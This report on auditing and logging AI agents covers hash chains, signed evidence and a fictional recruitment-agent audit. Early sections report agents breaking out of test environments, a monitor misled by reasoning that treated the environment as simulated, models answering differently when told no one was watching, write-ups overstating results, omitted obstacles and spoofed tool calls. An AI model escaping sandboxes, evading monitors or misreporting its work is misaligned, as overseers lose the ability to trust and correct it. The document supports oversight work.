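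Questioning the model afterwards was also unreliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers and was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply. Auditors treat inquiry as the weakest form of evidence even when they question people, and they have no reason to give an agent's answers more weight.

Visible reasoning can also mislead the software that companies use to read logs. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other break-ins but would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Claude did not try to conceal its actions in any of the four incidents, but in other test scenarios Anthropic has studied agents that altered records or hid a code change.

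An agent's final report can be wrong even when nothing has gone badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. A manager who read only the write-ups would have overrated both models. She would have needed the experimental results to correct her view.

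Agents can also fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did this more often than their predecessor in two tests. If the harness logs failed tool calls, a reader can still find the failed attempt to open the file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. A company using such instructions would have to record every change to them, as with any prompt that a control depends on.

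Visible reasoning may become less useful as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so. A company could therefore comply with a rule to log "the agent's reasoning" by keeping a file that contained very little of it.

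Visible reasoning is still worth keeping, because the institute warns that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. Recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) more often slipped past a monitor that saw only their actions. Anthropic's reasoning monitors caught most of the break-ins. A sensible rule would require companies to keep the reasoning where it exists, marked as the agent's own statement, along with separate evidence that the agent did what it reported.

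### What developers disclose about logging

Customers and regulators often can't tell from public information what an agent's log would contain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents. Twelve of the agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a usage limit. For many agents sold to businesses, it was unclear whether anyone could follow an individual run step by step.

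The index measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer keeps no logs. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts that outsiders could not see. But before buying an agent, a business may have to rely on the vendor's word about whether the agent records who it emails. A rule could require vendors to publish a list of the events and fields that their agents log by default. An auditor could check the list against a test run.

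### Incidents that nobody noticed

Incident reports can't show how often agents fail, because unnoticed failures go unreported. The known cases depend heavily on who happened to look and when.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | While gathering transcripts for METR |
| Earliest of the break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | In a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
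| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | In its own test logs |

The affected organization was not the first to notice in any of these cases. All three come from one company that kept its transcripts, searched them and published what it found. A company that did none of this would have no incidents to report, so it would wrongly look better to a reader who counted incidents. Any rule that judges companies by the number of incidents they disclose has the same problem.

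Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is better evidence than a collection of reported cases because it did not depend on complaints. But the search could still have missed cases, because the first scan excluded about 98% of the transcripts from further review and a Claude model reviewed the rest. Biased reasoning in a transcript had been enough to mislead another of Anthropic's monitors.

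The search found all four known incidents again, but this is only modest reassurance. A search that misses 44% of incidents would still catch all four about 10% of the time (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.098). The reassurance is weaker still because this calculation treats the four as a random sample, whereas Anthropic had already studied them when it designed the search.

An auditor could get a better estimate by having someone outside the search team plant 45 staged incidents among the transcripts. If the search found all 45, she could be 90% confident that it misses less than 5% of incidents of that kind. Auditors use the same arithmetic when they test a sample of 45 program changes and find no errors. The result would not apply to kinds of incident that nobody had thought to stage, and before September 28 probably nobody would have thought to stage a false witness statement.

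## Proposed log designs for agents, from hash chains to signed evidence

An investigator reading an agent's log needs to know whether anyone has changed it. Write-once storage, which US broker-dealers have long used, prevents changes. Most designs proposed for agents are instead tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect changes.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

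$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i)$$

Suppose a company's agent pays three invoices, for €120, €250 and €40. A toy hash function computes each payment's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the amount, and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Original log | After changing entry 2 to €205 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: €120 | 0 + 120 = 120, so 20 | 20 |
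| 2: €250 | 140 + 250 = 390, so 90 | 140 + 205 = 345, so 45 |
| 3: €40 | 630 + 40 = 670, so 70 | 315 + 40 = 355, so 55 |

If an engineer changes the second payment to €205 but leaves the stored fingerprints alone, anyone who recomputes them gets 45 where the file has 90. If the engineer corrects only that fingerprint, the third one no longer matches. But the engineer can recompute every fingerprint from the second entry onward and store 20, 45 and 55. The new chain is consistent, so no one can tell from the file alone that it was changed.

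Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Without the third entry, the remaining fingerprints, 20 and 90, are still correct, so a reader can't tell that the agent made a third payment. To detect either trick, somebody outside the company must have recorded the original log's length and last fingerprint, "3 entries, 70". The shortened log wouldn't match that record because it has only two entries, and the rebuilt one wouldn't match because it ends in 55.

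The toy function would be useless in practice, because changing €250 to €350 leaves the fingerprint at 90. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. *halo-record*, an open-source package that records what agents do, chains its entries with SHA-256. It first rewrites each entry in a standard format, so that harmless differences such as the order of the fields don't change the fingerprint. Anyone can check the chain without a secret key, but anyone with access to the file can also rebuild it.

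### Signatures, checkpoints and Merkle trees

A digital signature makes it harder to pass off a rebuilt chain as the original. The recorder signs the latest fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key. An engineer without the secret key can rebuild the chain but can't sign it, though the company can do both because it controls the key. Signatures may also fail to reveal that entries were removed from the end of the log. If the recorder signed every fingerprint, the shortened log still ends in one with a valid signature.

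The remedy is the outside note, or checkpoint. In *halo-record*, a "witness" periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, which reveal almost nothing about the agent's work. Entries written since the last checkpoint remain unprotected. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, up to 10,000 entries are exposed with daily checkpoints and up to about 400 with hourly ones. A rule that requires checkpoints should therefore specify how often they are made.

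Checking a hash chain requires every entry, which is a problem if a supplier wants to verify one payment and has no right to see the others. A Merkle tree solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, the recorder hashes the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 together, does the same for 3 and 4, and then hashes the two results into a "root". To show that entry 3 belongs to the log, the company supplies the fingerprint of entry 4 and the combined fingerprint of 1 and 2. The supplier recomputes the root from these and entry 3, and compares it with the published one.

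Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to this proof. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a recorder for agents called PunkGo. Its proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes. The design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

Those logs also support a consistency proof, which shows that a longer log begins with exactly the entries of an earlier one. If the company deletes an entry covered by a published root, it can't produce this proof. It could still keep two versions of the log and show one to its auditor and the other to a customer. The auditor and customer would discover this only by comparing roots, so the company should have to publish its roots where both can see them.

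### Agentic Process Evidence

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a design for programming agents called Agentic Process Evidence. A project's history shows what changed in the code, but not which agent sessions produced the change. Their design uses a signed statement to link the change to those sessions.

In the main example, a developer and an agent add a limit on how often customers can submit orders. The work takes three sessions, and a recorder uploads a log of each one to a registry. When the developer commits the change (saves it to the project's history), the recorder creates and signs a statement that identifies the change and lists the address and hash of each session log. Before release, a separate program called a gate checks the statement.

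| | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Session identifier; harness name and version; at least one event, with an identifier, kind and time | Parent session; agent; model requested and model used; inputs and results of tool calls |
| Signed statement | The outcome and its hash; kind of process; harness; accountable owner; result; start and end times; who created the statement and when | Session logs (mandatory for programming work); tools; policies given to the agent; task; human reviewers (mandatory when a developer works with the agent) |

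Kainan and Hershman want each session log to be as complete as the harness can make it. But a log with a single event and no tool inputs would still have all the mandatory fields, so a rule that required only "logs in this format" would guarantee very little. The reviewer field doesn't guarantee an independent review either, since in the example the developer who owns the change is also its only reviewer. A company that wants an independent review would have to make the gate refuse any change whose owner and reviewer are the same person.

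The recorder can capture events by subscribing to those the harness emits, reading the harness's transcript, or acting as a proxy between the agent and its model and tools. Each method captures only the calls that reach it. If one of the three sessions ran on a laptop without the recorder, the statement would list only two logs, and its signature would still be valid.

The gate blocks a release if the statement is missing, lacks a valid signature from an authorized signer, or is for a different change. It also blocks a release if a session log no longer matches its hash or if the change breaks a company rule, such as a list of permitted models. The setup needs care because GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, treats a skipped required check as satisfied. An auditor can test the gate by submitting a harmless change without a statement.

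Some rules, such as a requirement that the agent follow the company's design guidelines, can't be checked by comparing fields. For these, the company can have an AI model read the session logs and put its verdict in another signed statement. The signature protects the verdict from alteration, but the verdict may still be wrong.

The paper describes the components but "does not report them in operation", so it contains no evidence of how much the design costs or how often it fails. Its sample logs are also illustrations. In one, the agent reports that it added the limit in a new file, but the hash recorded for that file is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The hash is surely a placeholder, but a signature on that log would still be valid, and only a reader who compared the agent's message with the hash would notice the conflict.

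### Other designs

Brian Kuan wrote *halo-record*, which runs inside the agent and records its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Kuan told Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, that adopters so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. An outside witness that receives only a count and a fingerprint can reveal that an entry was removed, but not that a tool call was never recorded, so the project's page overstates what a witness can do when it presents one as the way to prove completeness.

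TRACE is a draft specification for evidence backed by hardware. Certain processors can measure the software they are running and sign the measurement, so an outsider doesn't have to trust the company's account of what software ran. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) combines such a measurement with the model's version, a hash of the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data, and a hash and a count of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't contain the calls themselves, so if the company loses the transcript, an auditor can tell from the sample record that the agent made three calls but not what they did.

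The security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026. Developers downloaded the TRACE reference library almost 135,000 times in ten weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), but downloads don't show how many companies use it for agents in service. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) submitted another draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, to the internet's main standards body. It defines a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning.

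The OpenTelemetry conventions are for monitoring, and the fields they list for agents include no hash or signature. When a program calls an agent, the only fields they always require are the kind of operation and the name of the model's provider, which, according to the conventions, may differ from the actual provider. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions now have their own repository, and the vendor TrueFoundry describes them as still in development, so an auditor would need to know which version a company used.

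### Unaltered, complete, true and sufficient

Even a log that is unaltered, complete and true may lack the facts that a legal question depends on. The table shows how far each design ensures that a log contains those facts and is unaltered, complete and true.

| Design | Unaltered | Complete | True | Sufficient for a legal question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by the company | Only if nobody rebuilds it | No | No | Depends on the fields |
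| *halo-record* with an independent witness | Yes, up to the last checkpoint | Exposes deleted entries, not unrecorded events | No | Limited, since it keeps only hashes and summaries of inputs |
| PunkGo | Yes against the agent, no against an administrator | Only for permitted actions that the agent submits | No, it records what the agent reports | Depends on the fields |
| Agentic Process Evidence | Yes for the listed logs, if the key is safe | The gate notices a missing statement, not a missing session | No | Names an owner, but most details are optional |
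| TRACE | Yes | Counts only the calls that reach the recorder | For the software and policy, not for tool results | Not without the transcript |
| OpenTelemetry | No | No | No | Only if the company switches on enough fields |

No design in the table proves that an entry is true, because hashes and signatures protect whatever the recorder writes. Auditors still need to compare the log with an outside record, such as the bank's list of payments, to check that it is true and complete.

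PunkGo's promise of completeness covers only the actions it permits. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of which exceeded the agent's permissions. PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted actions and, by design, left no entry for the five it refused. An investigator would want a record of the refused actions, since repeated attempts to reach a forbidden file may be the first sign of trouble. Zhang notes that recording them could be an optional extension.

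Whether a log is sufficient depends on the question it has to answer. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can support a yes-or-no finding about specific events only if it identifies the legal category of each event and the relation between events on which the answer depends. Janssen applies this requirement to four questions that a list of actions, times and permissions can't answer.

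| Question | What the record must add |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company's systems? | The category of the data, and whether the destination was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had authority to stop the action, and how much time they had |
| Did confidential information cross an internal barrier? | Whether the message used information from the confidential source |
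| Was the agent's authority valid when it acted? | What the authority covered, when it began, and whether anyone had revoked it |

In Janssen's main example, one agent is allowed to read confidential information about a planned deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The log shows a permitted reading and a permitted message, but there was a breach if the message used what the first agent had read. A hash chain could prove that nobody altered either entry, but it could not show whether the message used that information.

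The argument is convincing but close to the proof by Nian and colleagues that a log can't settle a question if it lacks a field the answer requires. It helps drafters identify which facts to look for. The log need not include the legal category if it identifies the folder an agent read, because the company can keep a separate, dated list of the folders that hold protected data. The link between the reading and the message is harder to reconstruct later, so a rule should require the company to record it at the time. Any log will miss some links, for example when an employee reads one screen and types into another.

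Janssen claims only that these facts are necessary, since a record that contains them can still be false or incomplete. Janssen plans an experiment in which one group of experts gets bare logs, a second also gets the links between events, and a third gets the logs, the links and the legal categories, but reports no results. Janssen writes that the criterion would be false or trivial in this setting if the experts with bare logs did as well as those with everything.

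The criterion also doesn't cover questions about patterns, such as whether an agent treats men and women differently. An auditor answers those by examining many decisions together, so every entry has to contain the same comparable fields.

### When several agents share a decision

Suppose the agent that pays invoices asks a second company's agent to check a new supplier. The second agent finds no problem, and the payment goes to a fraudster. Both companies may have flawless hash chains, but without a shared identifier an investigator may be unable to match their records.

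*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this evidence fragmentation. The agents' logs may also differ in format. They record what the agents did, but the reasons an action was authorized often exist only in instructions and working notes that the agents discard after the task.

Solozobov rates different systems on how much of the evidence for a decision they produce without extra equipment. Systems that follow fixed rules fully supply five of the six kinds of evidence, while groups of cooperating agents fully supply none. The ratings are Solozobov's own judgments, not measurements, and they don't apply to a single agent with a fixed set of tools.

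In the proposed remedy, each agent would record the task it received, the limits on its authority, the checks it made, the work it passed on and the result. An identifier would link each record to the record of the agent that assigned the work. Solozobov warns that an agent may invent its reasons afterwards, so the record should also include evidence from ordinary software, such as the result of a spending-limit check. Nobody has built this system yet. Agentic Process Evidence has a field for the parent session, but it is optional.

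Solozobov considers it impossible to determine which agent was responsible unless the records are linked. That goes too far, because the records can be matched safely if the second company checked only one supplier of that name all week. But the warning about company boundaries is sound, because a company can't force a vendor to reveal how its model or agent reached an answer. It can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't record the shared identifier. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably allow people to trace an agent's important actions to a person, limit them to what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards.

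### Whether the recorder must be outside the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can alter it, by mistake or on purpose. Kainan and Hershman therefore keep the log store and the signing key where the agent cannot access them with its tools. They cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The review found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

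A recorder that runs outside the agent can still log false entries. PunkGo runs as a separate program, but the agent executes each command itself and then submits the result. PunkGo checks the result's format but not whether the command ran. A proxy gives better evidence because it handles the actual request, although it misses any calls the agent makes by another route.

Recording actions seems to add little time. On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record an action that only read data and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, and it handled about 400 actions per second. At that rate, recording a day's 10,000 tool calls would add about 25 seconds. But Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because the program loaded all the earlier fingerprints each time it added an entry. At 10,000 calls a day, a company's log would reach that size in ten days. Zhang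 says the fault is in the implementation and that better programming could fix it.

The exposure of personal data is a stronger objection. A proxy handles the content of every call, so whoever controls it may be able to read customers' bank details. *halo-record* reduces this risk by storing a hash and a redacted summary of each input. The redaction looks for common formats of passwords and personal data, so it would probably miss a sentence about someone's illness. Hashes can also reveal personal data. If an input is just a date of birth, a computer can hash all 36,525 dates in a century almost instantly and find the match.

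Logging only hashes does have one advantage under data-protection law. Deleting a customer's details from a hash-chained log breaks the chain, but if the details are in a separate file and the log holds only its hash, the company can delete the file and leave the chain intact. Under Agentic Process Evidence, the signed statement similarly survives the deletion of a session log. An auditor could then confirm that the log existed, but not what was in it.

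The company also depends on whoever runs the recorder. If the recorder fails, the agent must either stop or continue without a record, and a rule should specify which. A witness that the company runs proves nothing to its customers, so somebody has to pay an independent one. Kuan plans to fund *halo-record* by selling that service. Because the format is open, a customer or auditor could run a witness instead, and either could keep copies of the checkpoints in case a commercial service closed.

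These objections apply to giving an outsider the full log, but much less to keeping the log and the signing key away from the agent, or to sending an outsider an hourly count of entries and a fingerprint of the log. An auditor can test both protections on a copy of the system. She first instructs the agent to change an old entry, and the attempt should fail. Then she has an administrator delete the entry and rebuild the chain, and checks whether she can detect the deletion from the last count and fingerprint the outsider received.

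## A logging obligation drafted and tested for one recruitment agent

Suppose a hotel group uses an AI agent to handle job applications. The group and all figures about it are fictional. The agent reads each application, queries the group's staff database and a public register of qualifications, ranks the candidates for each job, and emails rejections to those below a cut-off. A recruiter must approve each rejection before the agent sends it. A vendor built the agent and runs it on its own servers, using a model hosted by another company. The emails go out through the hotel group's mail server. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor is the provider, the hotel group is the deployer, and the system is high-risk because the Act lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use.

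The contract between them has one sentence on records: "The parties shall keep appropriate logs of the agent's activity and review them regularly." An auditor could report a clear breach only if there were no logs or nobody had ever opened them.

Published checklists would only partly help the hotel group. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into guiding questions for recruitment systems. The questions cover which events the system captures, who receives alerts, and whether the provider has arranged audits of the log's completeness. These are the right questions, but the checklist doesn't specify which answers would pass. Buscemi and colleagues list four record-keeping checks, all of which concern procedures and documents. None tests how the system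 behaves, so an assessor could confirm that logging is "in place" while emails go unlogged.

### The clause, element by element

The table replaces the contract's one sentence with nine provisions.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | The vendor shall write and store the log. The hotel group shall check it, and shall answer to examiners for the whole clause. |
| Events | The log shall have an entry for every tool call, including failed and refused calls; every ranking; every recruiter's decision; every change to the model, prompt, tools or logging settings; and every approval still missing after two working days. |
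| Fields | Each entry shall give the time, application number, model version, prompt version, action, target and result. A ranking's entry shall add the facts and points behind it and the cut-off. An email's entry shall add the approval number and a message number that also appears in the mail server's list. |
| Time limit | The harness shall not send an email until the log store has confirmed its entry. It shall write everything else, including the result of each email, within one minute. |
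| Independent recorder | Nobody who can change the agent may be able to change the log or the mail server's list. Every hour, the log store shall send the hotel group its number of entries and latest fingerprint. |
| Retention | Both companies shall keep their records, including the applications, for at least six months, and until an auditor has reported on the period and the time limit for discrimination claims has passed. |
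| Reading and follow-up | Every day, software shall match the log against the mail server's list and report each difference to a named reviewer, who shall explain it within two working days. Otherwise the agent shall stop sending rejections. |
| Examiners' access | Within five working days of a written request, the hotel group shall supply the log, the mail server's list, and the queries that produced both files. |
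| Deviation | A deviation is an event without an entry, a wrong or missing field, or a missed deadline. A missing entry for a rejection or an approval is serious, however few are missing. A record that nobody can produce counts as missing. |

The old sentence made "the parties" responsible, so each could have blamed the other. The draft makes the hotel group responsible for everything, including a log it doesn't store. That is fair only if the vendor has to hand the log over, and the vendor depends on the company that hosts the model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the Act only partly guarantees that this information will be passed along. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary contract terms, but the Office had not published any when they wrote.

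A common objection to rules like this one is that detailed lists of events become outdated. If the vendor lets the agent make phone calls next year, a list that named only emails and database queries would leave them out. The phrase "every tool call" would require the agent to log them, but nobody could show that the log included them all, because the only outside record in the draft is the mail server's. The hotel group would have to add the phone company's list of calls to the clause before the new tool went live.

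The clause on missing approvals follows CEN's draft, which counts the absence of an expected change as an event. Software can detect a missing approval because the clause sets a limit of two working days.

Punzi and colleagues also ask providers whether they log every borderline decision, such as a candidate just below the cut-off. If every ranking's entry gives the points and the cut-off, nobody has to define "borderline" in advance. But the log then contains facts about thousands of people, and privacy is the strongest objection to the draft. Using application numbers instead of names helps, as does keeping the applications in a separate store with stricter access, but an auditor can't check the rankings unless somebody keeps the applications.

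The draft requires the companies to keep every application. Keeping a random tenth would be enough to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but nobody could then check the cases of nine out of ten applicants who complained. Most of the people whose details are kept will never complain, and a data-protection authority might reasonably prefer a shorter retention period.

Under the time limit, the agent can't send an email while the log store is down. This delay is harmless for a rejection, since the applicant can wait an hour. The same provision could be dangerous for an agent that shuts a valve, so a general law shouldn't copy it without exceptions.

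The companies have to keep records long enough for the audit as well as the law. If they kept them for only the Act's minimum of six months, an auditor who came once a year would find half the year's records missing. They have to keep the mail server's list for just as long, because the auditor needs it to test whether the log is complete.

### The tests and what would pass

An auditor can now write a test for each property of the log before she sees any of it. If she finds no errors in a sample of 59, she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%.

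| Property | Risk | Control | Evidence | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A rejection leaves without an entry | The harness waits for a confirmed entry; software compares the records daily | Log and mail server's list | Match every email by message number | Every email has an entry |
| Accuracy | An entry misstates what happened | Ordinary code, not the model, fills in the fields | Entries, emails and the database's own records | Compare 59 random entries with the other records | All 59 agree |
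| Integrity | Someone alters or deletes an entry | Hash chain, with hourly fingerprints at the hotel group | The stored fingerprints | Recompute the chain; on a copy, delete an entry and rebuild the chain | Every fingerprint matches; the hotel group detects the deletion |
| Access | Someone who can change the agent can also edit the log | An approved list of accounts and rights | Live permissions and staff lists | Check every account; attempt a forbidden edit | No unapproved account; the edit fails |
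| Changes of model or prompt | A new version breaks the log | No version goes live before it passes fixed test runs | Versions in the entries; dated test results | Look up the test results for every version in the log | Each version passed before its first use |
| Human approval | A rejection leaves without a real decision | The harness blocks emails without an approval number | Recruiters' approval records | Match every email to an approval; plant 20 wrong rejections | Every approval predates its email; recruiters stop all 20 |
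| Review of alerts | Nobody acts on a difference | A named reviewer has two working days | Alerts and the reviewer's notes | Check every alert; send ten unlogged emails on unannounced days | The reviewer traces every email on time |

The harness's wait and the daily comparison both protect completeness, because either can fail. In the PCAOB's terms, the wait is a preventive control and the comparison is a detective one. The PCAOB notes that effective internal control often combines both kinds.

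Clear pass criteria encourage box-ticking. A recruiter could approve 100 rejections in ten minutes without reading them, and every approval would still come before its email. The auditor uses the planted rejections to test for this. She creates fictitious applicants who plainly meet the requirements, marks them for rejection, and mixes them with the real ones. If the recruiters stop all 20, she can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 14% of equally obvious errors. Recruiters might learn to recognize planted cases, so she should follow the PCAOB's advice to vary her tests from year to year and keep them unpredictable.

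But even unpredictable tests can't show that the hotel group's hiring criteria are sensible. The group could pass every row of the table while rejecting good receptionists under a foolish rule.

### Ninety missing entries

The first audit covers January to June. The agent sent about 100 rejections on each of 124 working days. The auditor watches an employee run the query on the mail server, which lists 12,400 rejections. The agent has its own sending address, so this count excludes emails that employees wrote by hand. The log has entries for 12,310 of the 12,400.

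She matches the records by message number and finds that every log entry has a matching email, but 90 emails have no entry. All 90 went out on a Tuesday and Wednesday in March, just after the vendor switched to a new model version. She doesn't rely on totals because they can hide missing entries. If the log had also contained 30 entries for emails that never went out, the totals would have differed by only 60.

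Had she drawn a random sample of 59 emails instead, she would probably have missed the gap. The missing entries are 0.73% of the total, so the chance of picking at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{90}{12{,}400}\right)^{59} \approx 0.35$$

A clean sample would have supported only the correct conclusion that fewer than 5% of entries were missing, but the clause allows no missing entries. She would have needed a random sample of more than 300 emails for a 90% chance of finding a missing entry, whereas software can match all 12,400 emails in seconds.

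She could also find the gap by using the dated list of changes to choose which emails to sample. The agent sent 200 emails in the two days after the update, so 45% of them had no entry. Five emails picked at random from those two days would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. Sampling after a change is useful for tests that need a person's judgment, such as checking the facts behind a ranking, because she can't do those for every applicant.

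### Cause, severity and repair

Each of the old model's replies had contained at most one request to send an email. The new model's replies sometimes contained two. On those two days, 20 replies contained one request and 90 contained two. The harness sent all 200 emails but waited for a confirmed log entry only once per reply, so it logged 110. On Thursday the vendor went back to the old model because the new one was slow, and the gaps in the log stopped.

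The vendor's specification called for one confirmation per reply, and the harness followed it, so the fault was in the control's design rather than its operation. The fault had existed since the agent's launch, and it would break the log again with the next model that sent two emails in one reply. The new model had passed the vendor's fixed test runs, but none of them included such a reply. The row for model changes in the control table therefore counts as a pass, although the change broke the log.

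The daily comparison detected 47 differences for Tuesday and 43 for Wednesday, and the reviewer closed both reports on time with the note "caused by model update". The note is true and meets the draft clause, which requires the reviewer only to "explain" each difference. "Explain" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", so the clause should instead say that, for each difference, the reviewer shall identify the application, check that an approval exists, and restore the missing entry.

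If the reviewer had done this, seven of the emails would have stood out. The auditor looks up all 90 emails in the recruiters' approval records and finds approvals for 83. The harness had also checked for an approval number only once per reply, so the second email in each pair went out unchecked. Most of those had an approval anyway, but the hotel group rejected seven people without a recruiter's decision.

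Under the PCAOB standard, the severity of a weakness depends on what it could let through. This one could have let through any number of unapproved rejections, so it is no less severe because only 90 entries out of 12,400 were missing. Another control can make up for a weakness only if it is precise enough to catch the resulting error. The daily comparison caught the missing entries, but nobody used it to look for missing approvals, so it doesn't reduce the severity either. The auditor reports a serious deviation. She would have done so even if all 90 approvals had existed, because the clause treats every missing entry for a rejection as serious. In that case, though, she could have added that no applicant was rejected without a recruiter's decision.

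The vendor has to make the harness check every email separately and add a two-email reply to its test runs. The hotel group has to reconsider the seven applications and tell the applicants. It should also reconstruct the 90 entries from the mail server's list and the approval records, and add them at the end of the log, marked with their source and the date of reconstruction. Inserting them among the March entries would hide the failure and break the hash chain.

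The fault dates from the launch, so the auditor extends the comparison of emails back to then. The harness may also have dropped database queries whenever a reply contained two of them. The mail server's list can't reveal this, so she needs the database's own record of queries. Staged replies with two emails would prove that the repair worked, but several weeks of clean daily comparisons wouldn't, since the old model never triggers the fault.

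### Re-performing a ranking

For a job as night receptionist, the hotel group awards 10 points for each year of experience, up to 50 points, plus 30 for a first-aid certificate and 20 for good English. The cut-off is 60. According to the log, one rejected applicant had three years' experience, no certificate and good English, for a total of 50. The auditor reads the application and finds the certificate on its second page, which makes the correct total 80.

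If she runs the model on the application again, the result may be different. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) classifies the reasons. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software often picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gave "no certificate" a probability of 10%, about one reading in ten would contain that mistake. A small difference can then grow, because the agent acts on the text and the result of each action becomes part of its next input.

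Engineers can make the random choices repeatable by fixing a starting number called a seed. But fixing a seed doesn't preserve the public register of qualifications as it was in March, and customers of hosted models may have little control over the randomness. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 did not let users set the "temperature", which determines how random the choices are, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

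Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem either. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the calculation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero, the least random setting. If the hosting company has replaced the model since March, no setting will restore the old version.

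Exact replay is possible, but it slows the system down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed the effect of batch size and got identical output from a small model 1,000 times in a row. This cut throughput by about 61.5%, so a server that ranked 1,000 applications an hour would rank about 385. Another project, LLM-42, limits the slowdown by applying the stricter method only to requests that need it. With either approach, an auditor can replay a run exactly only if the vendor used the method during the original run.

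A replay is therefore weak evidence about one applicant. The model may find the certificate this time even if the log was accurate, and missing it again wouldn't make the rejection right. The auditor can learn more by examining each part of the decision separately.

| Step | Can she repeat it exactly? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the application | Not reliably | Reads it herself and compares the facts with the log |
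| The agent looks up the register | Only from the recorded result | Checks that the agent used that result |
| Ordinary code adds the points and applies the cut-off | Yes | Recalculates the total |
| The recruiter approves the rejection | No, since it is a judgment | Asks a second recruiter, who hasn't seen the first decision |
| The harness sends the email and writes the entry | Yes | Feeds the model's recorded reply into a copy of the harness |

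The addition was correct here, but the reading was wrong. Feeding a recorded reply into the harness doesn't involve the model, so the result doesn't depend on chance. Running this test on one of the two-email replies from March would have exposed the missing entries immediately.

The steps can be separated only because ordinary code computes the total from recorded facts. If the model produced "50 out of 100" and then listed reasons, the auditor would have no calculation to repeat, and those reasons might have played no part in the score. The draft clause therefore limits how the vendor can build the agent. A model that judges the whole application might choose better receptionists than a table of points does, but a hotel group using one would have to accept weaker evidence about each decision.

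Running the model repeatedly can still measure how consistent it is now. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that runs need not be identical, as long as they don't differ in ways that matter to the process. For this agent, the most important difference is whether an applicant passes the cut-off. The auditor could take 59 stored applications, run each ten times with the same input, and count how many applicants pass in some runs and fail in others. The hotel group would have to set the acceptable number beforehand.

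She should count individual applicants because averages can hide the problem. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports that GPT-5's success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs of the same programming task, but the number of valid answers changed between runs for 10 of the task's 43 requirements. An applicant's result could likewise depend on the run even if the agent's average is stable.

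### Who should test, and how often

The testing has to be divided because nobody in the example is both close enough to the agent to test it every day and independent enough for outsiders to trust the result.

| Who | What they test | How often | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (provider) | Fixed test runs | Before every change | It judges its own work |
| Hotel group (deployer) | Comparison of emails; planted rejections | Daily by software; quarterly by internal auditors | It can't see inside the vendor's system |
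| Notified body | Nothing, since recruitment vendors assess themselves under the Act | Never | The Act gives it no role for this agent |
| Outside auditor | The whole control table, over the whole period | Yearly, and after a serious deviation | The hotel group chooses and pays her |
| Authority | Any row, starting from the raw records | At random, and after complaints | The Act sets no inspection cycle |

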